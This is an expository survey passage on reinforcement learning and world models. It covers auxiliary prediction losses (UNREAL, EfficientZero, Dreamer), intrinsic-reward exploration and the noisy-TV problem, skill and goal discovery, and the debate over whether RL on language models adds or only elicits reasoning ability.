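In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind added extra tasks to a model-free agent and called the result UNREAL. They divided most of the agent's view into 400 patches and trained it to work out which actions would change each patch the most. It also learned to predict whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, and practised estimating values on recent experience. On 13 levels of a three-dimensional game, the extra tasks raised the agent's average score from 54% to 87% of a human expert's, and UNREAL needed about a tenth of the experience to match the original agent's best performance.

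Despite the word "unsupervised" in the title, none of these tasks involves predicting an observation. Changing a patch is a small RL problem with its own artificial reward. UNREAL is therefore evidence that an agent learns faster when it has signals beyond its main task's reward, but not that those signals have to be predictions of what it will see.

EfficientZero, a version of MuZero from 2021, is a more direct test. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, argued that reward, value and policy do not provide enough signal to train the environment model when data are scarce. They added a self-supervised loss. After the model has predicted the hidden state *k* steps ahead, *ŝ*ₜ₊ₖ, the encoder turns the frame that really arrived into a hidden state, *s*ₜ₊ₖ, and training brings the first closer to the second. Leaving out some small networks that process both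 states first, the loss is

*L* = −Σₖ cos(*ŝ*ₜ₊ₖ, *s*ₜ₊ₖ),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. As in JEPA, the target is a representation instead of a picture.

The agent played each of 26 Atari games for two hours. The table shows its scores when each of its three improvements to MuZero is removed. A score of 0% means random play and 100% means human performance.

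| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the self-supervised loss | 88% | 34% |
| Without the new way of predicting rewards | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for outdated experience | 147% | 84% |
| Original MuZero | 56% | 23% |

The median is the better guide, because a few games inflate the mean. EfficientZero scored 414 points in Breakout to the human player's 30.5, and that game alone accounts for more than a quarter of its mean. The self-supervised loss mattered most on either measure, and removing it cut the median by more than two-thirds.

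Ye and colleagues also froze the trained networks and tried to reconstruct images from their hidden states. Without the self-supervised loss, they could still reconstruct the current frame from its hidden state, but they could not recover recognisable images from the states the model predicted for later frames. With the loss, they could, at least roughly. Reward-only training had preserved much of the information in the current frame without teaching the model to predict what later frames would look like. However, the decoder seems to have learned from the encoder's states, so the model's predicted states may have contained some of the same information in a form that this decoder could not read.

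Later work with different designs supports the result. In *Simple, Good, Fast*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) built an agent that practises inside a learned model. It doesn't reconstruct images and has no memory beyond the last few frames and actions. It learns its representation by predicting the next representation, with VICReg's penalties to prevent collapse. When they removed the prediction term but kept the penalties, performance fell clearly in most of the five games they tried, though not in *Kung Fu Master*.

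### Dreamer's two sources of learning

Hafner and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of learning from reward and learning from observation, using the third version of Dreamer. The agent's representation normally learns both from reconstructing frames and from predicting task-related quantities such as reward. On a varied set of 14 tasks, the researchers blocked one of these signals at a time, so that the corresponding predictor still trained but could no longer change the representation. Blocking the reconstruction signal hurt performance much more than blocking the task-related signal. Dreamer's representation could therefore learn most of what it needed for these tasks without the task-related signal.

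This is strong evidence about Dreamer, whose designers had tuned everything else to work with reconstruction. It does not show that agents in general need reconstruction, since *MuDreamer* and *Dreamer-CDP* work without it, using other prediction objectives.

Dreamer 4 (2025), which learns from video before it receives any reward, took the same idea further. Its main data set contained about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, with a record of their mouse and keyboard commands. To find out how much of that record the model needed, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap hid most of it and tested how well the model's generated frames followed new commands. With commands for 100 hours, or 4% of the video, the model did as well on one measure as a model trained on all the commands, and reached 85% of that model's score on another. With 10 hours, it did noticeably worse but still learned a good deal.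 When the commands covered only Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model could also apply them, less accurately, in the game's two other dimensions, which look very different.

Dreamer 4's results suggest that a fairly small amount of labelled experience can make up for the commands missing from online video, as it did for V-JEPA 2. The results come from a single game with consistent rules, and the agent collected a diamond in fewer than 1% of its test episodes. The study also had no reward-only agent for comparison, and could hardly have had one, since an agent that learns only from rewards can't learn from video without them.

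### New levels and new tasks

A higher score in a familiar game does not show that an agent has a more general model. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Ankesh Anand and colleagues at DeepMind trained MuZero on games with randomly generated levels and tested it on levels it had never played. Planning, a self-supervised objective and a larger variety of training levels each helped, and combining them gave the best results on the benchmark at that time.

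They also tested the agents on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which an agent practises some tasks and then has to learn others. This resembles the room in which the charger starts to work only when the screen is red. The same ingredients did not reliably help here. A model that works for a new maze in a familiar game may lack what an agent needs to open a drawer after practising only button pushing.

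MuZero did not acquire a general model from reward alone, and adding a prediction objective did not give it one either. Both versions learned only from data that agents collected while pursuing the training tasks, and a prediction objective cannot teach an agent about things that never appear in its data. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2, by contrast, could learn from large collections of video that people had recorded for other purposes.

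### When an extra objective does not pay

The main contrary evidence comes from Xiang Li, Jinghuan Shang and colleagues, in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022). They added many different self-supervised losses to model-free agents that learn from images. These agents did not perform meaningfully better than agents trained on reward alone with slightly altered copies of the images, such as shifted or cropped ones. An automated search for the best combination of losses did not change this, and no method was best in all the environments, which included a real robot.

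Altering the images is a simple way to teach the network, without a prediction objective, that a small shift of the picture does not change the situation. Researchers had probably credited self-supervised losses with some of the gains that came from this technique. It matters in newer systems too. When Robine and colleagues removed it from their agent, the agent performed poorly in all five games.

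The scores that Ye and colleagues collected for earlier agents may help reconcile these findings with EfficientZero's. DrQ, which relies on altered images alone, had a median score of 27% of human performance. CURL, which also trains the network to recognise two altered versions of the same image, had 18%. SPR, which predicts its own future representations, had 42%, and EfficientZero, which also plans with its predictions, had 109%. Perhaps learning to recognise an image adds little to training on altered copies, whereas learning to predict the results of an action adds something new, especially for an agent that uses the predictions to plan. These agents differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

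Predicting every pixel can even lower an agent's final score. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained their original agent to reconstruct its view in three mazes, it learned faster at first but ended up with lower scores than it had without the extra task. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked best. The game's walls and floors often shimmer and pulse, while the objects that give reward are rarely in view. The researchers suspected that the network was mostly learning to reproduce the scenery, much as Graves had warned about textures.

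The amount of data also matters. When Guei and colleagues compared MuZero with and without a decoder after long training, the decoder made little consistent difference. The version with the decoder was somewhat stronger at Go, by a margin equivalent to winning about 62% of games, and it scored higher in *Ms. Pacman* but slightly lower in *Breakout* and *Pong*. EfficientZero's large gain came from agents with two hours of experience. This fits the expectation that an agent can eventually learn what it needs for one game from rewards, and that predicting observations mainly speeds up the learning. Dreamer is an exception to this pattern because it relies heavily on reconstruction.

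### Whether reward alone yields a general model

The weak form of the by-product claim is true, and RL can produce more than reflexes. Agents trained on reward have learned to fill in missing observations, remember the layout of a house, and plan many moves ahead. In the last two cases, the agents had no component designed to hold a model.

The strong claim, that reward produces a general model, has little support. The blind agents forgot their detours, the grid-world models covered only the directions that the agent relied on, and MuZero's model became less accurate as actions became less likely. In each case the gaps were where accuracy would have added little or no reward, as the television example would lead us to expect. None of these experiments found an agent that had learned to predict something irrelevant to its reward.

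Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that all these agents were small and had narrow tasks. Wijmans and colleagues showed that agents trained in one house memorised routes, while agents trained in many houses learned to map. An agent with thousands of different goals might have to model nearly everything, as the theorems about general agents suggest. To settle this, researchers could train a large agent from random weights, using reward alone on a very wide range of tasks, and then change the task as in the example of the red picture. Anand and colleagues' results on Meta-World are a discouraging hint, but they come from a small set of tasks and are five years old.

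Even if an agent trained on reward alone did develop a general model, this would probably be an inefficient way to get one. In EfficientZero, a single self-supervised term roughly tripled the median score for the same two hours of play, and Dreamer's representation learned more from the frames than from the rewards. For designers, which prediction objective and data to use seems to matter more than whether to use a prediction objective at all. People who wanted better agents did come up with useful objectives, which gives the research claim some support, but they had to add those objectives deliberately after finding that reward did not supply them.

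## Agents that explore without an outside reward

Agents that pursue a task tend to learn little about the rest of their world, and Klindt and colleagues found that data from such an agent can even spoil a learned model. One remedy is to take the task away for a while. The kitchen robot could spend a week opening drawers, dropping spoons and running the tap before anyone gives it a job. It still needs a way to choose between these actions, so designers use an intrinsic reward, a number that a program computes from the agent's own experience, such as how badly its world model predicted the last frame. An RL algorithm then maximises this number as it would the score in a game.

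### Unsupervised learning, RL or both

A robot that explores without an outside reward is doing both reinforcement learning (RL) and unsupervised learning. "RL" describes the procedure, and "unsupervised" describes the source of the signal, since no person labels the robot's data or judges whether it did well. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as parts of one system. People still have some influence, because, as *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out, an engineered signal defines what counts as progress. The same is true of next-word prediction, which is still considered unsupervised.

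The hybrid matters to the dispute because an agent can choose its data. *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark* (Laskin and Yarats, 2022) emphasises that RL agents influence what they see next, whereas language and vision models learn from a fixed collection. Suppose the robot has to find, to the nearest millimetre, how far a cup 64 mm wide can stick out over the table's edge before it tips. If the robot always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result provides one bit of information, and six pushes are enough. It would need about 130 pushes if it chose the distances at random. A robot that only watches videos of kitchens might never find out, because people rarely leave cups half over an edge.

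### Curiosity and the random television

The oldest intrinsic reward is the error of the agent's own predictions:

*r*ₜ = ‖*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ − *s*ₜ₊₁‖,

where *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ is the observation that the model predicted and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the one that followed. Schmidhuber used this reward in 1990. The agent seeks out whatever its model gets wrong, the model trains on the results, and the agent moves on once they no longer surprise it. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber conceded that this rests on an optimistic assumption, that the model will improve wherever its error is high.

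The assumption fails for random noise. Suppose the robot can open a drawer, run a tap or watch a television, and each try at the drawer or the tap halves the model's error there. The television has four pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The model's best prediction for each pixel is ½, so its error on the television is always √(4 × ¼) = 1.

| Number of tries | Error, drawer | Error, tap | Error, television |
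|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

A robot that always picks the largest error opens the drawer once and then watches the television forever. It never touches the tap. Schmidhuber's remedy, from 1991, was to reward learning progress, the amount by which training reduces the error:

*r*ₜ = *e*(θₜ) − *e*(θₜ₊₁),

where *e*(θₜ) is the model's error before it trains on the latest observation and *e*(θₜ₊₁) is its error afterwards. The first try at the drawer now earns 0.8, the first try at the tap earns 0.4, and the television earns nothing. After seven tries, this robot's errors on the drawer and the tap add up to 0.2, compared with 1.6 for the robot in front of the television.

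*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent learned far more slowly, though it sometimes came to reach the goal reliably. The study adds that events that aren't random can cause the same problem if the agent's model is too small to predict them or cannot observe their cause.

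Measuring progress is harder than the formula suggests. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid in which each square on the left always shows the same pattern of 200 pixels, while each square on the right shows a new random pattern on every visit. They let agents explore the grid for 35,000 steps and then measured the model's error on the left half, where the patterns can be learned.

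| Intrinsic reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed ½ for every pixel would have an error of √200 × ½ ≈ 7.07, so the agent that maximised prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for progress avoided the trap but still did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the variability of an estimate based on a single observation. Another likely reason is that training on a random picture slightly lowers the model's error on that picture, which looks like progress. Their method trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain at each square, and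 subtracts that from the current error. The second network only has to learn how hard each square is to predict, so its estimates were useful long before the world model was accurate. However, random movement is unusually effective in an open grid, and they have not yet tested the method on anything larger.

Other researchers changed what the model predicts. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent that predicts pixels would keep watching. Its method instead measures prediction error in a representation meant to include only what the agent can affect or what can affect it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this fails if the agent has a remote control for a noisy TV, because the noise then depends on its actions.

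Another option is to train several predictors and reward the agent for going where they disagree. The predictors disagree about what is in an unopened drawer, but given enough data they all predict the same grey average for the television. The agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) planned its exploration inside a learned world model, using this disagreement as the reward. When it later received a task, it could practise in that model without any more real experience, and on some tasks it performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had trained on the task's reward. However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) described robust exploration around noise as an open problem.

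### Discovering skills

Curiosity rewards an agent for what it finds out. Skill discovery rewards it for what it can reliably bring about. The agent receives a random skill number *w* at the start of each episode and acts on it, and a second network tries to work out *w* from the states *z* that the agent reaches. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the two,

*I*(*w*; *z*) = *H*(*w*) − *H*(*w* | *z*),

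which is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A well-known method called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") turns this into a reward at each step,

*r* = log *q*(*w* | *z*) − log *p*(*w*),

where *q* is the second network's probability for the true skill and *p* is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the robot earns 2 + log₂ 0.9 ≈ 1.85 bits if the network is 90% sure of the right one, and nothing if the network can only guess. The robot therefore benefits from going to a different corner of the kitchen for each skill.

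The weakness is that small differences between skills can earn as much reward as large ones. A robot that holds one finger at four distinct angles also earns the full 2 bits, without touching anything. Newer methods address this. METRA, for example, measures the distance between states by how long it takes to get from one to the other. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) notes that METRA can learn to move simulated bodies from camera images. Skill discovery also has theoretical support. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that maximising mutual information is the best preparation for the worst-case unknown reward, but only if the agent later adapts by one particular procedure.

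### Learning to reach goals

In the third approach, the agent practises reaching many different states. It can learn from failures as well, because an attempt that ends in the wrong place still shows how to get to that place. Wang and colleagues use a contrastive loss for this. For each state *s* and action *a*, a network has to pick out the state *g* that the agent really reached later from a batch of states taken from other episodes:

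*L* = −Σᵢ log [ exp *f*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *f*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ) ], with *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = −‖φ(*s*, *a*) − ψ(*g*)‖.

Here φ and ψ are learned representations that training brings close together when the action tends to lead to the goal. The policy chooses actions that maximize *f*. Picking the right state out of 512 provides up to 9 bits, whereas learning whether an attempt succeeded provides at most 1. This answers part of the argument that RL supplies too little information to train a large network.

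Someone or something must choose the goals. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, has a second agent search for difficult ones, where the difficulty of a goal is

*d*(*g*) = 1 − (success rate over the last *K* episodes of practice).

The system trains on goals with an estimated difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. A robot that opens a drawer 98% of the time would stop practising that, and it would not yet attempt tasks it would almost certainly fail.

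*Understanding the World Through Action* (Levine, 2021) makes the broadest case for this approach. Levine argues that an agent that can bring about any possible outcome must understand how its actions affect the world, so learning to reach every goal amounts to learning a kind of world model. This might even be better than learning to predict observations, because it trains the agent to produce outcomes, which are what people will later want from it. The argument resembles the theorems of Richens and colleagues, but without an outside reward. Levine concedes that many tasks do not consist of reaching one particular state, such as keeping the kitchen clean while someone else cooks.

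### The benchmark of 2021

Until 2021, researchers tested these ideas on different tasks with different RL algorithms, so nobody could say which worked best. *URLB: Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight methods that differed only in their intrinsic reward.

| Family | What earns reward | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Errors or disagreement in predictions | ICM, Disagreement, RND |
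| Data-based | Observations far from earlier ones | APT, ProtoRL |
| Competence-based | Skills that lead to distinguishable states | DIAYN, APS, SMM |

Each agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged walker or robot arm. It explored for up to 2 million steps without an outside reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task such as running, flipping or reaching for a point. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task's reward for 2 million steps.

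The best methods scored between 40 and 70%. When agents received exact measurements of their bodies, starting from random parameters worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. When they had to learn from images, pretraining helped more, but most scores were lower. Skill-discovery methods were the weakest group, and none had the best average on any task. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer pretraining didn't improve the agent or made it worse. This is the opposite of what happens with language models, and Laskin and colleagues considered it perhaps the biggest drawback.

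A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly perfect scores with a model-based agent. It also explained that these scores showed less than they seemed to, because the agent was tested in almost the same environment it had explored. A world model that fitted that one environment was enough to do well.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

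Most RL agents use networks of two to five layers, whereas large language and image models can have hundreds. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents trained with the contrastive loss could use deeper networks. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing a cube (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
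| Four-legged "ant" in a big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid in a big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000× |

The largest ratios come from tasks where the small network almost always failed, so the scores are more informative than the ratios. Performance tended to jump at a certain depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the target, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze. Scores in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network stayed at 512 because training became unstable. Training took 134 hours at 1,024 layers and 3 hours at 4. Standard RL algorithms gained nothing from extra depth, which suggests that the self-supervised loss made the difference.

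In one experiment on whether choosing data matters, a "collector" agent explored while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A deep learner therefore could not make up for poor exploration. But when Wang and colleagues trained on existing collections of recordings, greater depth severely hurt performance in two of three environments. The method does not yet benefit from scale on existing data, which is the kind that made pretraining successful.

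The designers also helped these agents by giving them up to 268 exact numbers describing their situation, instead of camera images, and by setting the range of goals to practise. The agents had no separate world model, so their success supports self-supervised RL in general rather than model-based RL in particular.

### Results from 2026

In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrastive loss with a prediction of when the agent will reach its goal and stay there for several steps. With 32 layers, their agents beat the 64-layer contrastive agents in 7 of 12 environments. In a maze four times the usual size, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the contrastive agents stayed below 30%. Their agents fell behind on the hard version of the cube task, because an agent that starts with random movements rarely touches the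 cube and so has little to learn from.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* makes the widest comparison, testing 24 intrinsic rewards in the same Dreamer-type agent. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, and skill discovery again did poorly from images. On 25 simulated control tasks, several agents matched an agent trained on the task's reward before they had any practice on the task. In Craftax, a small game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached 51% of the reward-trained agent's performance.

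Its best agent in Craftax combined novelty within the current episode with novelty over its whole life. After 500,000 further steps with the game's reward, it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the exploring agent had already taken 5 million steps without reward, so it used more experience in total on a single task. Exploration is worthwhile only if the agent reuses its model for several tasks or if rewards are hard to provide.

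Pappalardo's agents explored grid worlds with several rooms and then faced new goals and rules. Within 20 episodes, they reached more than twice as many goals as agents pretrained with DIAYN. But in two of the three benchmarks, they earned no reward on 60% of the tasks, even after time to adapt. The agents chose their own goals within a kind of goal chosen by a person, and that person's choice greatly affected how well they later did on a door-unlocking task. The agent scored 0.75 when its goals had specified how many objects of each kind the grid should contain, but 0.02 when they had specified the grid's exact arrangement.

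Some of these methods have been used on real robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints, trained in simulation without task rewards. A person can then give it a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, and it acts without further training. *I-BFM* (2026) extends this to carrying, pushing and kicking objects by combining exploration with unlabelled recordings of movement.

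### Whether the method or the environment sets the limit

None of these agents is nearly as broad as a pretrained language model. The most general of them can move one body in many ways or find their way around one family of simple games. Their environments are part of the reason. Even a perfect learner in a maze would learn only about the maze. And once agents score 100% on simulated walking, that benchmark can no longer show whether one method is better than another. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* also attributes the low scores in Craftax to the environment, because the same agents did well from images on the walking tasks.

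That explanation is only partial, because Craftax is still far simpler than a kitchen. If a method reaches only half the standard in Craftax, or seldom touches the only cube in a room, the method itself has a problem. In Craftax, extra practice inside the learned model even made agents worse at adapting afterwards, probably because the model was accurate only for situations they already knew. A richer environment would contain more to learn, but also more distractions, such as televisions showing random images, and longer sequences of steps before anything interesting happens. The environment limits how much an agent can learn, but current methods often fall well short of that limit.

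Pretraining on text avoids the exploration problem because the people who wrote the text had already done the exploring. An agent that starts from nothing has to repeat that work with a much cruder sense of what is interesting. Agents have an advantage over passive learners because they can choose their data, but this is probably most useful to an agent that already knows enough to choose well. This favours learning from recordings first and exploring second, as the direct view recommends. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* proposes experiments along these lines, in which curious agents would start from pretrained visual models, as well as separate experiments in varied simulated households.

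## Reward training on top of pretrained language models

Language models already learn from recorded data before they learn by acting. Companies pretrain a model to predict text, usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, and then apply RL to tasks whose results a computer can check. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution or run code against tests, so nobody has to grade the attempts.

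### Why the reward comes second

Suppose the problem is to count the ways five different cups can stand in a row if the red one and the blue one must not be neighbours. There are 120 orders in all, and the two cups touch in 48 of them, so the answer is 72. With GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the model writes a group of attempts, say 16. A program gives a reward *r* of 1 to each attempt that ends in 72 and 0 to the others. Each attempt then gets a score,

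*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive score more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative score less probable.

If the model solves the problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 56% of the time. When there is exactly one, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the success scores +3.87 and each failure −0.26. The method that worked becomes more likely, which gives the model more successes to learn from later. If the model never solves the problem, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing, however many times it tries.

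| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 100% | 0% |

A network with random parameters is effectively in the top row. If it chose blindly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular ten-token solution about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. It might write only "72" once in 100,000 attempts, but rewarding that guess would teach it to say "72" rather than to count. Pretraining moves the model into the rows where it succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce correct solutions.

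Pretraining is sometimes not enough preparation for RL. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, applied the RL algorithm GRPO to language models that had to shop on a website, do household chores in a text simulation, or answer questions with a search tool. Models that went straight to RL trained unstably and did worst on all three tasks, while models that had first imitated expert demonstrations did better.

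### The case that RL only draws out ability

RL may teach the model something new, or it may only make the model use what it learned in pretraining. Pachocki takes the second view in OpenAI's post on its losses. In what he calls a simplified account, pretraining creates the abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL elicit them. His example is GPT-4's written-out reasoning, which OpenAI then deliberately trained for to build its reasoning models. He concedes that newer algorithms can blur the boundary between the stages.

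The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared pretrained models with RL-trained versions of the same models, using a measure called pass@*k*. A model makes *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

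pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This measures how reliable the model is when *k* = 1, and how many problems it can solve at all when *k* is large.

In a hypothetical example, a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. RL raises the success rate on A to 90%, but the model stops trying the unusual method that B requires, so its success rate on B falls to 0%.

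| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@*k* | RL-trained model, average pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL-trained models did better when *k* was small, but base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128 than its RL-trained version did. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote.

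A model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind a model's correct answers to school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

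According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), the problems are lost because learning to solve some problems can lower a model's success on others. RL reinforces what already works often, so the model solves problems with a low initial success rate even less often. Eventually they drop into the top row of the table for GRPO, where the model gets no signal that could help it solve them again.

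Pass@*k* can understate the practical value of RL, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if somebody can pick it out. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a project has ten steps, and RL raises the success rate on each from 1% to 90%. If the steps are independent and the model cannot retry them, its chance of finishing the project rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 35%. The base model can sometimes do each step, but it would not finish the project in any realistic number of attempts. RL can therefore give a model what amounts to a new ability on long problems, even when it seems only to draw out an existing ability on short ones.

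### Problems the starting model could not solve

To answer Yue and colleagues directly, researchers need a task that the starting model fails however often it tries. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built one in *RL Grokking Recipe* from Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented new puzzles and a new programming notation for the solutions, so the answers could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

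A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it, as expected from how GRPO calculates its updates. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model began to improve, but its reward soon levelled off, and almost none of its programs were completely correct. The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, and the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps before its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

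Occasional chance successes can help explain the 450 steps. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 in total. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps, and each success would make the next slightly more likely.

This is good evidence that RL can take a model beyond what it could otherwise reach in any practical number of attempts. The partial credit mattered, though, because it distinguished nearly correct attempts from other failures. The model could also already program and follow written rules, so it was combining existing skills. In related tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately. They did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the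 ball's motion repeat.

Other replies are more mixed. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects mathematics problems that particular base models fail in 1,024 attempts. Three RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model each solved fewer than 10% of these problems, also with 1,024 attempts. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes part of the limit to a common training rule that keeps the model close to its starting point. It reports that models trained with a different rule solved problems that the base models could not solve in many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead relies on the order of the training problems.

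Sun and colleagues accept that RL mostly sharpens existing skills when the tasks are easy or the training setup is weak. Yue and colleagues also limit their claim to current methods, and recommend more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment. The two sides disagree more about how typical each result is than about the experiments.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Those experiments used small open models. In December 2026, Kaplan compared the pretraining losses of much larger models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed report on Kaplan's post.

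| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so a loss of 0.279 does not mean that Claude predicts better than GPT-4o. Among OpenAI's models, the loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5, which had no comparable reasoning training, gained 10 points over GPT-4o from better pretraining but still scored well below o3. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

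According to Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year. A gain of 22 points would have taken more than three years at that rate. The best score overall has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch's scores for o1 and o3, about 143 and 147, are close to Anthropic's.

However, the comparison mixes the effect of RL with the effect of longer reasoning. Both o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before answering, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 normally answer more directly, so some of the gain comes from using more computation per question. Longer reasoning alone does not seem to be enough, at least for small models. When Zhang and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter model reason for longer without training it to do so, its success rate on household chores rose only from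 25.0% to 28.4%. RL probably teaches a model to use longer reasoning well, in which case the two effects are hard to separate even in principle. A fairer comparison would give each model the same number of tokens per question, so that GPT-4o could make many short attempts while o3 made one long one.

The figures also cannot separate the effect of RL from that of everything else done after pretraining, such as training on worked solutions. Two models that predict OpenAI's code equally well may still differ in other subjects.

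The figures fit both sides of the dispute. Pachocki mentions that written-out reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. On his account, o3 scores higher because RL brought out more of the ability that the same pretraining had provided. Kaplan's comparison refutes the idea that loss determines what a finished model can do, but finding out whether GPT-4o could already reach o3's solutions would require a test like pass@*k* on these models.

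RL could also explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI's help with research. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the speed of OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If large-scale reasoning RL caused the change at OpenAI, it may have reached Anthropic a year later.

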